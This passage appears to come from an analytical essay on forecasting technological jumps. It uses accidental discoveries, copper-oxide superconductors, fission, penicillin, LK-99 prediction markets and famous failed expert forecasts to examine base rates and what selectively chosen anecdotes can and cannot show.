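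The 50% figure is the least reliable. It probably comes from PatVal, a survey of European inventors, although ScienceAlert does not name the survey. The questionnaire, *European Inventors' Survey 2003* (2003), went to about 25,000 inventors in six countries. *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) analysed answers about 9,017 patented inventions. An unplanned invention need not be an accident, though ScienceAlert calls the unexpected half "happy accidents". For example, an engineer with no research plan might think of a better hinge during the train ride home, after wanting one for years.

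A reasonable estimate is that somebody has reported a lucky moment in about one in six major scientific discoveries. The share that would never have happened without the luck must be smaller, because some of the discoverers, or their rivals, would have made the discovery anyway.

### The wrong way round

One major discovery in six may have involved an accident, but the share of accidents that lead to a major discovery could still be tiny.

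Suppose historians list 200 great discoveries and find that 20 of them, or 10%, were accidents. Suppose also that scientists made two million unexpected observations over the same period, such as strange readings, odd colours and contaminated dishes. The chance that one of these observations led to a great discovery is then 20 in 2,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The 10% figure is therefore 10,000 times too high as an estimate of how often an unexpected observation leads to a great discovery.

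Every published figure in the table above is the chance that a discovery was accidental. None of the studies counted the odd observations that came to nothing, and it is hard to see how they could have. Ross and colleagues describe a "publication bias" in stories of serendipity, because people tell such stories only when they end well.

There are probably very many such observations. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings of molecular biology laboratories and found that unexpected results were routine. The researchers usually suspected a mistake in their methods first, and they were often right.

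Following up odd results can be a good use of time even if only 1 in 100,000 leads to a great discovery. Suppose the other 180 great discoveries came from 18,000 planned projects, a success rate of 1 in 100, which is a thousand times higher. Suppose also that each project took one researcher five years, while checking an odd observation took a day. The projects would have taken 90,000 years of work, or 500 years per great discovery. At 250 working days a year, checking all two million observations would have taken 8,000 years, or 400 years per great discovery. On these invented numbers, following up odd results is a slightly better use of time.

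The comparison still makes the odd results look better than they should, because most of them turn up during planned work that somebody else has paid for. Plunkett, for example, had a cylinder to cut open only because DuPont wanted a refrigerant.

### Why rare accidents keep happening

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, any particular odd observation is unlikely to lead to a great discovery, but researchers collectively make a great many of them. If the observations are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* leads to a great discovery is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ᴺ.

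| Odd observations | Expected great discoveries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |

A field that produces 20,000 odd observations a year has about an 18% chance of a great accidental discovery in any one year, and an 86% chance over ten years. A forecaster could be fairly confident that one will happen within the decade without knowing who will make it or what it will be. Similarly, insurers can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year but not which ones.

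To do this for a real field, a forecaster would need to know both the number of observations and how much they differ from one another. If 100,000 observations come from 1,000 different experiments, each repeated identically a hundred times, they may amount to only 1,000 independent chances. The probability of a discovery would then be 1% rather than 63%.

Yaqub quotes a real example of this from the physicist Max Delbrück. Many scientists had exposed bacteria and viruses to ultraviolet light and counted the survivors. More survive if they are kept in daylight afterwards, but careful experimenters had missed this because they always used the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were less careful about where they put their plates, so their results varied and they discovered the effect. Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness". The sloppiness has to be limited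 because a researcher who changes everything at once can't tell what caused the result.

Somebody also has to recognise the discovery and follow it up. Aaron Kellner and Lewis Thomas each injected rabbits with a plant enzyme and saw the animals' ears flop. According to McCay-Peet and Wells, only Thomas pursued it, and it led him to a discovery related to rheumatic fever. This case is unusually informative because it includes the scientist who missed the discovery. In another of Yaqub's examples, about 500 people saw William Ramsay make his newly discovered gases glow at a lecture, but only Georges Claude saw that neon could be used for commercial lighting.

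In the invented example, the 1 in 100,000 could be the product of a 1 in 10,000 chance that an odd observation is important and a 1 in 10 chance that someone recognises its importance. If so, scientists have missed nine important observations for every one they followed up. Doubling the chance of recognition would double the number of accidental discoveries without any extra experiments.

A laboratory's routines can also hide a discovery. Barry Marshall spent months trying to grow the bacteria that his colleague Robin Warren had seen in stomach samples. His attempts failed because the laboratory threw away any plate that showed no growth after two days, and the bacteria needed longer. Over one Easter weekend, somebody accidentally left the plates in the incubator for five days, and the bacteria grew.

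### Can new tools make accidents predictable?

Krauss argues that accidental discoveries are much less random than they look, because they usually follow soon after someone first uses a powerful new instrument or method. Researchers found cells with an improved microscope, X-rays with a discharge tube, and a planet outside the solar system with a new spectrograph. Others with the same instruments could have made the same discoveries, so none of them depended on one person's luck.

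In the calculation above, a new instrument raises the chance of a discovery per observation for everyone who has it. This helps explain why several people sometimes make the same "accidental" discovery at about the same time. Forecasters can also watch for new instruments, whose arrival is much easier to see than the accidents that follow.

But the sample includes only major discoveries, so it can show how often a new tool came before a discovery, not how often a new tool leads to one. Suppose new tools came before 160 of 200 great discoveries, or 80%, with a different tool for each. If scientists introduced 320 new tools in that time, half of them led to a great discovery, but if they introduced 16,000, only 1% did. To turn Krauss's pattern into a forecast, someone would have to list new tools as they appear and record what each one leads to, if anything.

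### Forecasting an accident with a particular result

A forecaster usually wants to know whether an accident will lead to one particular breakthrough, which is much less likely than an accident leading to something important. In the field where odd observations number 20,000 a year, we can expect two great accidental discoveries over ten years, with an 86% chance of at least one. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the breakthrough in question, the expected number is only 0.04, and the chance of that breakthrough happening by accident within the decade is about 4%.

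The 1 in 50 is the hardest number to estimate, and a list of famous accidents doesn't help, because historians chose them knowing how they ended. A forecaster has to name the result beforehand, and nobody in 1878 was estimating the chance that a chemist would discover a sweetener because he forgot to wash his hands.

Accidental discoveries should be more common when many people are already working on the problem. Goodyear's mixture touched the stove because he was handling rubber and sulphur every day, and he knew at once why it mattered that the rubber hadn't melted. A cook who dropped the same mixture on a stove would probably have cleaned it off without seeing its significance.

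## When a single discovery produces a jump

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident in 1928. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 while looking for something else, and two physicists at IBM found a new family of superconductors in 1986 through a deliberate search. On the measures that AI Impacts examined, fission and the superconductors each led to a jump of more than a century of progress, but penicillin did not lead to a jump of even ten years. In these cases, whether the discovery was an accident doesn't explain whether progress jumped. It is more useful to look at what the researchers found and how people later measured its effect.

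### Superconductors and the 30-kelvin limit

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. That temperature is given in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero, or −273°C. The first known superconductor, discovered in 1911, was mercury, which superconducts below about 4 K. By 1973 the record was 23.3 K, and it stood for 13 years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the accepted theory seemed to set a limit at about 30 K. Müller and Bednorz (1987) pointed out in *High-temperature superconductivity* that a straight line through the past records would have reached 30 K only in 1990.

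Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz had decided that the metal alloys other physicists were testing would not superconduct at any higher temperature. They thought high-temperature superconductivity required a strong interaction between electrons and crystal vibrations, and they expected to find it in some metal oxides, which are ceramics. From 1983 they tested oxides containing nickel or copper. In 1985, according to Université Paris-Saclay, they turned to a compound of barium, lanthanum and copper that Bernard Raveau had recently discovered, and began to vary its proportions. At the end of January 1986 the resistance of one sample started to fall sharply at 35 K.

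Most physicists were sceptical until a group in Tokyo confirmed the result that November. Within weeks, other groups reached 40 K and then 46 K by changing the ingredients, and a group in Houston reached 52 K by putting the original compound under pressure. The Houston result suggested that some related oxide might superconduct above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. Early in 1987 the same group and its collaborators found one, YBCO, which superconducts at up to 93 K.

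AI Impacts estimates that the 1986 compound was 26 years ahead of the trend and YBCO 140 years ahead. The record temperature had risen by 0.41 K a year between 1911 and 1986, so YBCO's extra 58 K equalled about 141 years of progress at that rate, achieved in one year. The 1986 discovery broke the supposed limit, but the larger jump came from people following it up.

The 140-year figure also depends on leaving out the intermediate records. If the 46 K result counts as the previous record, YBCO was only about 85 years early and would not qualify as a large discontinuity. Someone who followed the field month by month saw the record rise in several quick steps and, after the Houston experiment, had some reason to expect another.

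The record was 125 K by April 1988 (Physics Today, *The Tc to Beat is 125 K*, 1988) and reached about 133 K in 1993. At ordinary pressure it then stood still for more than thirty years, so the faster progress that often follows a jump lasted about six years here. If the record had kept rising from 1993 at 5.7 K a year, which is AI Impacts' estimate of the pace after the jump, it would have reached room temperature in about 2021. Researchers finally raised the record to about 150 K by squeezing a copper oxide to nearly 300,000 times atmospheric pressure and then releasing the pressure very quickly, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

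### Fission and the explosives trend

In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons and expected to find elements about as heavy as uranium. In December 1938 they found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, which makes a chain reaction possible. Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and physicists had been doing similar experiments since 1934 without realising that they were splitting nuclei.

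The United States exploded the first atomic bomb six and a half years later. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the Manhattan Project cost $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of it for building factories and producing nuclear material. Almost everything between the unplanned discovery and the jump in explosive power was planned.

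According to Grace, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is eleven more doublings, or between five and six thousand years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years from more exact data, and more than 3,000 using the other trend lines it tried.

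AI Impacts thinks the gap between chemical and nuclear energy was a more direct cause of the jump's size than one common explanation, critical mass (the minimum amount of material a chain reaction needs). If all of it splits, a kilogram of uranium releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The bombs of 1945 released only a tiny fraction of that energy for their weight, but a design a thousand times worse would still have been more than twice as powerful as the best chemical explosive of the same weight. Almost any working bomb would therefore have produced a jump. Critical mass mattered because it ruled out the weak early versions that might have filled the gap.

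The new bombs were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy. These are AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The estimates are rough. The second row relies on a story in which an admiral asked the pilot just before take-off what the bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The TNT price also excludes the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. But the estimates show no sign of a jump in 1945 anywhere near as large as the jump in power per unit of weight.

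AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the reason may be that people search hardest for improvements in the qualities they care about most, so they find many small ones, and armies care more about cost than about weight. Another part of the explanation is that physicists learned about fission late. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that a bomb was already worth its enormous price when they realised it was feasible, so the United States started on it almost at once, without a long period in which small programmes made small gains.

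### Why penicillin left no jump in the syphilis data

Penicillin took longer than the bomb to go from discovery to use. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, thirteen years after Fleming noticed that a fungus stopped bacteria from growing, and it became widely available only after 1945, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) looked for its effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated.

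Reported syphilis cases in the United States fell by about 80% in fifteen years. The largest one-year change, in 1944, equaled only four years of earlier progress, though the earlier data went back just to 1941. Death records go back further, and their largest departure from the trend equaled five years of progress. It came around 1940, two years before American manufacturers had made enough penicillin for ten patients. The government had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may partly explain this, but AI Impacts admits that the timing is strange.

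Before penicillin, doctors treated syphilis with drugs made from arsenic and bismuth, which reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed the course. But the course took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it. Penicillin took about eight days. If both treatments cured 90% of those who finished, and everyone finished the penicillin, then the old drugs cured about 23 of every 100 patients who started and penicillin cured 90. On those assumptions, penicillin cured four times as many of the patients who started treatment without raising the cure rate among those who finished. Even a fourfold gain might not stand out from the earlier trend, because the arsenic drugs had replaced mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have worked.

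Syphilis is therefore a hard test for penicillin. Survival from infections that had no good treatment might well have jumped, but AI Impacts didn't measure it. National death rates also respond slowly to any new drug, because somebody has to manufacture it, distribute it and persuade doctors and patients to use it. The superconductor record, by contrast, changes as soon as one laboratory tests one good sample.

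### How often a search sets a record

A simple model helps separate luck from a real change in what researchers are searching through. Suppose chemists test substances one at a time, and every result is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the first *n* results is equally likely to be the best, so the *n*th result has a 1/*n* chance of being a new record, whatever the distribution looks like. The chance is 10% for the tenth substance and 0.1% for the thousandth.

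By the same reasoning, if chemists have tested *n* substances and test *k* more, the chance of at least one new record is *k*/(*n* + *k*). Another 100 tests have a 50% chance of producing a record after the first 100, but only about a 1% chance after the first 10,000. Records are therefore much more frequent in a field where little work has been done.

How much a new record improves on the old one depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very good results become rare. In a *Pareto tail* with index *a*, the chance that a new record is at least *r* times the old one is 1/*r*ᵃ. If *a* is above 1, the new record is on average *a*/(*a* − 1) times the old one.

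| Tail index | Average new record | Median new record | Chance of at least ten times the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.5 | 3 times the old one | 1.6 times | 3.2% |
| *a* = 3 | 1.5 times the old one | 1.3 times | 0.1% |

With the lower index, most new records are modest, but a few enormous ones raise the average. A forecaster who has seen only a few records could easily miss this, because the enormous ones may not have happened yet.

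In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum built a model of the whole economy on this kind of search. With a Pareto tail, doubling the best result takes 2ᵃ times as many draws in total, or about 2.8 times as many if *a* is 1.5 and eight times if *a* is 3. Kortum used the growing difficulty of beating the record to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply. In his model, each product improves in jumps, but the economy grows smoothly because it averages over many products. This is one reason to expect fewer jumps in broad measures than in narrow ones.

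Fission doesn't fit the model of a single search, because it gave weapon designers a different distribution to draw from. The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful by weight as the best earlier explosive. Even with *a* = 1.5, only about one record in 100,000 would beat the previous one by that much, so chemists would almost certainly never have found such an explosive by testing more chemicals.

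The timing of YBCO's discovery is harder to explain than the size of the jump. YBCO raised the record by a factor of about 2.7. About one new record in four would be a jump that large if *a* is 1.5, and one in nineteen if *a* is 3. Suppose physicists had tested 10,000 materials by January 1986 and tested 500 more in the following year. If the draws were independent, the chance of a further record would have been about 5%, yet there were several. The draws were not independent, because copper oxides resemble one another and physicists knew where to look after the first success. A forecaster who sees a surprising result from a new family of materials should therefore expect more records soon, even in a field where they have been rare.

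### Designs with many parts

A superconducting temperature is a property of a single substance, but most technologies combine parts that have to work together. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) modelled such technologies in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*. In their model, an engineer redesigns one part, which also changes the cost of the parts connected to it. The engineer keeps the change only if the combined cost of all these parts falls.

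Progress is slower when each change affects more parts, because an improvement to one part is likely to make something else worse, and the engineer has to reject most of the changes. In the simplest version, if every change affects *d* parts, the total cost after *m* attempts is proportional to 1/*m* raised to the power 1/*d*. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts when *d* is 1, but a thousand times as many when *d* is 3.

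Having many parts also limits how much a single success can do. If a machine has ten equally expensive parts and someone finds a way to make one of them for nothing, the machine becomes only 10% cheaper. But McNerney and colleagues also found that if a few parts are hard to improve because they are connected to many others, the whole design may stagnate for a long time and then improve suddenly.

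The evidence from real trends is less clear. Grace thought it would make intuitive sense if measures that depend on fewer parts were more likely to jump. However, eight of the trends in the AI Impacts study were closely related to basic physics, and they were not especially jumpy.

### LK-99 as a test

The 2023 claim that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor had several features that favour a jump. It concerned a single substance in a little-studied family, and its discoverers proposed a new physical effect to explain it. They claimed that LK-99 superconducted up to 400 K, which is hotter than boiling water and about three times the record at ordinary pressure. In the record model, one new record in 27 would be that large if *a* is 3, and about one in five if *a* is 1.5, so the size alone was no reason to dismiss the claim.

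The claim's reference class was a better reason for doubt. The forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* quotes the chemist Derek Lowe, who wrote that all such claims to date had "fallen apart on closer inspection". One group at the University of Rochester had already had a paper retracted and was about to have another retracted. Lowe gave no count of failed claims, but Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate for any count. After 5 failed claims and no successes, the chance that the next one is right is 1/7, or 14%. After 8 it is 10%, and after 30 it is about 3%.

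A broader class, all claims of a new superconducting record, would be more favourable to LK-99, since it includes the copper oxides that most physicists doubted in 1986. Lowe noted that other laboratories could check LK-99 quickly, as they could the superconductors of that period. The recipe was to grind two simple compounds together and heat them to 925°C in a sealed tube. Such an easy recipe makes fraud less tempting, though the claim could still be an honest mistake.

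Forecasters and bettors put numbers on the claim as the news came in:

| Date (2023) | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Will anyone publish a replication attempt before 4 August? (Metaculus) | 52% |
| 31 July | Will the first attempt confirm the claim? (Metaculus) | About 10% |
| Soon after 31 July | Will two independent groups replicate it by the end of the year? (Polymarket) | 26% |
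| At the peak, around the start of August | Will it replicate? (several markets) | 40% to 60% |
| 28 August | The same | 5% to 10% |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *Will an attempted replication of LK-99 superconductivity be published before August 4* (2023), and the Polymarket figure from Wccftech's *The quest for ideal superconductor*. On 31 July, Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* noted that the two biggest markets were within one percentage point of each other and took this as a sign that they were working well. But agreement between two markets shows only that their bettors were reacting to the same news. Four weeks later, the same blog's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* called the markets "dumb" and pointed out that on one site, Manifold, the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records, and the largest bets in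 favour came from people without them.

Two pieces of that news stood out. A physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published calculations suggesting that the material's electrons had a pattern often seen in high-temperature superconductors, and on 1 August two researchers in Wuhan posted a video of a flake partly lifting off a magnet. To move from 10% to 45%, someone would need evidence about seven times as likely if LK-99 was a superconductor as if it wasn't. The video was much weaker evidence than that, because ordinary magnetic materials can also partly lift off a magnet. The calculations assumed that copper atoms sat in a particular position in the crystal, and the physicist noted in the paper that another position was more stable.

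Laboratory results, however, did not support the claim that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) reports that material made by the published recipe did not levitate. Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, found no sign of superconductivity in their samples either. Some groups reported zero resistance below 100 K, but without the expulsion of magnetic fields that a superconductor should show. *Deciphering the Enigma of Cu-Doped Lead Apatite (LK-99)* (2023) describes a likely explanation for the original fall in resistance: copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes its crystal structure as it cools.

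Manifold's main question, *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023), closed as "No" in January 2025. This doesn't prove that 45% was too high, since an event with a 45% chance is more likely than not to fail to happen. But 10% was much easier to justify from the record, and the news that pushed the markets up was weak evidence that LK-99 was a superconductor rather than an ordinary material. Forecasters could reject LK-99 and still expect a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A small group on Metaculus had a median date of 2052 for one.

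### Which features favour a jump, and which delay its use

The three real discoveries differ on most of the features that seem to matter:

| | Copper-oxide superconductors | Fission | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure depends on | One substance | A complete weapon | A nationwide health system |
| New physical effect? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold? | None for the record; 77 K for cheap cooling | Critical mass | None obvious |
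| Earlier effort | Much on alloys, little on copper oxides | None on fission weapons | Decades on syphilis drugs |
| Largest jump | 140 years | About 7,000 years | Under 10 years |
| From discovery to use | Decades for most uses | Under 7 years | About 13 years to the first patient |

A jump is more likely when a measure depends on one ingredient, because a single success can then change the whole result. A new physical effect can open up possibilities that can't be predicted from the old trend. A threshold can hide gradual progress until it is large, or rule out the weak versions that would have come first. When little effort has gone into a problem, nobody has yet found the easier improvements.

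None of these makes a jump likely by itself. Grace guesses that the twentieth century saw about 70 advances in basic science as important as the ones behind nuclear weapons and the copper oxides. She links only those two, about 3% of the total, to a large robust jump. The true share could be higher, because AI Impacts examined only 38 trends, but a forecaster who expected a jump from every major scientific discovery would usually be wrong.

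The delay between a discovery and its use comes mostly from the work of turning the result into a product. Copper oxides are brittle, and engineers needed many years to make them into long wires that carry large currents. Penicillin was difficult to purify and produce in quantity until wartime governments and drug companies invested heavily in it. Fission needed enormous new factories, and the United States had them running within a few years because it was at war and willing to spend almost any amount.

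## What the failed forecasts of famous scientists show

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts study, and writers also use them to argue that experts can fail to see a breakthrough that is close. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, rely on the same three stories:

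- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Ord writes that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the very next morning.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Less than four years later he was in charge of the first one.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

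Ord concludes that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt that a technology will arrive, but that the scientists' record isn't good enough for us to bet our lives on those dismissals.

Yudkowsky argues that a technology two years away feels much the same to an expert as one fifty years away, because in both cases the expert doesn't see how to build it. He adds that the date depends on the few people who know the most, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools, which will improve. He concludes that nobody should wait for a clear signal before preparing for general AI, because he expects no signal that everyone accepts until general AI exists.

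In Bayesian terms, Yudkowsky claims that an expert's "fifty years" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that experts would say it about as often when the technology is two years away as when it is fifty years away. Testing this requires statements from both situations. The three stories all come from the last ten years before success, so they can't show what experts said when the technology was far off.

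### What Rutherford, Fermi and Wright said

Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association on 11 September 1933, and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported the "moonshine" remark two days later. Accounts of his exact words differ. In one, he said only that nobody could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time, which was true. In another, from a 1939 biography, he said that physicists could not control atomic energy well enough for commercial use and "are not likely ever to be able to do so". Only the second is a forecast, and it was proved wrong when Britain opened a commercial-scale nuclear power station in 1956.

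In *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of tapes from around 1960, Szilard confirms that a newspaper report of the speech set him thinking. He remembered stopping at a red light on Southampton Row in London. As he crossed, he realised that an element that released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't say that this happened the next morning. The BBC's *A Point of View* puts it early in the morning, while the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* puts it on the afternoon of the day he read the report.

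Szilard also did not know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but other physicists were not enthusiastic, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard needed. On 21 December 1938, after his experiments had ruled out indium as well, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction.

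Szilard's letter is better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than Rutherford's speech is. Szilard had spent five years hoping for a chain reaction, and he gave up the month Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in uranium, the element he needed.

When Szilard heard in January 1939 that uranium could be split, he wanted physicists to keep work on chain reactions secret. His colleague Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that a 10% chance isn't remote if it might kill you.

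This conversation took place by about the beginning of February. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons, and Fermi soon detected them in his own experiment. Fermi was therefore testing the possibility he had called remote, and within weeks he had good reason to raise his estimate. But according to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), another two years passed before he believed that anyone could build a bomb.

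The 10% figure comes from Szilard, who gave it some twenty years later, after Fermi had died. Byers knew both men in Chicago and recalls that they no longer seemed to be on speaking terms. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he has no citation.

Wilbur Wright told the third story himself on 5 November 1908, seven years after the remark, in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France as he accepted a medal. In the version in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he added that the mistake had shocked him into giving up prediction. He had written in a letter of May 1900, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". If he did tell Orville that flight would take fifty years, he was probably wrong about when people would fly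 rather than whether they could.

### Aird's reply and the answers to it

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) largely agrees with the conclusions of Ord and Yudkowsky but thinks the stories support them less clearly than the two writers suggest.

Aird's first point is that Rutherford's remark helped bring about the idea that proved it wrong. Szilard took the remark as a personal challenge, as Wattenberg (1993) also says in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*. Aird therefore finds the error less astonishing than "the very next morning" makes it sound. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the effect of his own speech. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly provoked discoveries, the most confident ones would be the most dangerous.

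Aird doubts that dismissive forecasts regularly help cause the breakthroughs they rule out. The question matters less than it seems, because Rutherford would probably have been wrong even if Szilard had never read his forecast. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without any help from Szilard's idea.

Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Aird points out that, if so, the speech would be weak evidence of what Rutherford believed.

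Aird argues that Fermi's forecast of a 10% chance of a chain reaction wasn't a failure just because the reaction happened. Ord mentions only the "remote possibility" in his main text and leaves the 10% to a footnote. Yudkowsky says that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes the same forecast sound much worse. One commenter replied to Aird that "remote" misleads listeners whatever the speaker means by it, so a badly worded forecast can do as much harm as a wrong one. Aird accepted part of this but noted that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did.

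The third point is about secrecy. Most people learned about nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that outsiders find out late. Aird replies that the bomb was a secret wartime project. Even Harry Truman heard about it only when he became president. AI research in 2020 was much more open, though a commenter expected it to become more secretive as AI grew more powerful. The leading AI companies have since stopped publishing many details of how they build their best models.

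But nuclear research wasn't secret at first. A French group reported in *Nature* on 18 March 1939 that uranium fission releases neutrons, and the papers by Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues came out in April. Anyone who read the journals could have known that a chain reaction was a serious possibility more than three years before the first one.

Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the remark, misremembered it or been exaggerating out of frustration. A commenter objected that this is speculation, and Aird has no evidence for any of the three. Even if the story is true, a complaint to a brother is weak evidence of how far to trust forecasts that experts publish.

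Another commenter warned that a critic can find some excuse for almost any failed forecast of the twentieth century. Each of Aird's doubts is reasonable, but applying them only to failures would make experts look better than they are. In a proper study, researchers would have to decide which forecasts count before looking at how they turned out.

### Why one failed forecast says so little

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose Fermi was perfectly calibrated and gave a 10% chance to twenty unrelated events over his life. The chance that at least one of them happened is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

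Now suppose he was far too sceptical, and the events he gave a 10% chance happened half the time. An event picked at random from these would be five times as likely to have happened as it would be if he were calibrated. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that he was too sceptical should raise it to 56% after picking one at random and finding that it had happened.

But writers repeat this story because the event happened. If uranium had released no neutrons, people would have forgotten Fermi's 10%. Writers could have found a story like it whether or not he was calibrated, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the 20% should barely change.

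Wright's forecast of fifty years has a similar problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. If flight had a 1 in 50 chance of arriving each year, then "fifty years, on average" was the right answer in 1901, and there was still a 4% chance of flight within two years. Out of a hundred such technologies, about four would arrive that soon and make their forecasters look foolish. Real research builds on earlier results, so people close to the work should be able to do better than this, but some embarrassing forecasts are still unavoidable.

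Aird makes the same point about the whole set of stories. He guesses that people found them by looking for examples of expert error, or already knew them from earlier searches of the same kind. The table shows that such a search reveals little.

| Share of experts' dismissals that are right | Chance that four picked at random are all wrong | Chance that someone looking for four wrong ones finds them |
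|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 million | Nearly certain |
| 50% | 6% | Nearly certain |
| 1% | 96% | Nearly certain |

The last column assumes that experts have made at least a few thousand such dismissals. Four failures that someone went looking for are almost no evidence of how often experts fail, whereas four dismissals picked at random that all proved wrong would be overwhelming evidence against experts. One commenter defended small samples by pointing out that weighing a single jelly baby tells you a lot about what jelly babies weigh, but this holds only if nobody searched the packet for the heaviest one.

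The best answer to Aird uses a different denominator, the hundred most important technologies. Another commenter suggested that nuclear weapons and aeroplanes would both be on any such list. If both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of the technologies on the list did, however the writers found their examples. This is a sound way to get a minimum, but it doesn't show how much higher the true share is, and it counts technologies that surprised the public rather than those that experts misjudged.

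A fair test of experts would use forecasts written down before the outcome, each with a deadline and preferably a probability. It would include correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual motion machines, and hopeful forecasts that failed. Independent judges would score the forecasts and compare them with a simple alternative, such as a base rate. The test would also need many forecasts, because even if a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, the number that happen could easily vary from 4 to 16 by luck.

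### Forecasts for the year 2000

The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts meets some of these conditions. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the forecasts independently on a five-point scale. The top grade, "Bingo", was for a remarkable forecast that had come true, and the bottom grade, "What?", was for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters were thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

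Muehlhauser (2016) found in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

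Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because Kahn and Wiener go on to list 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a range of 17% to 83%. The first hundred must then have had probabilities above 83%. So they expected at least 83 of those innovations to arrive, and about 45 did.

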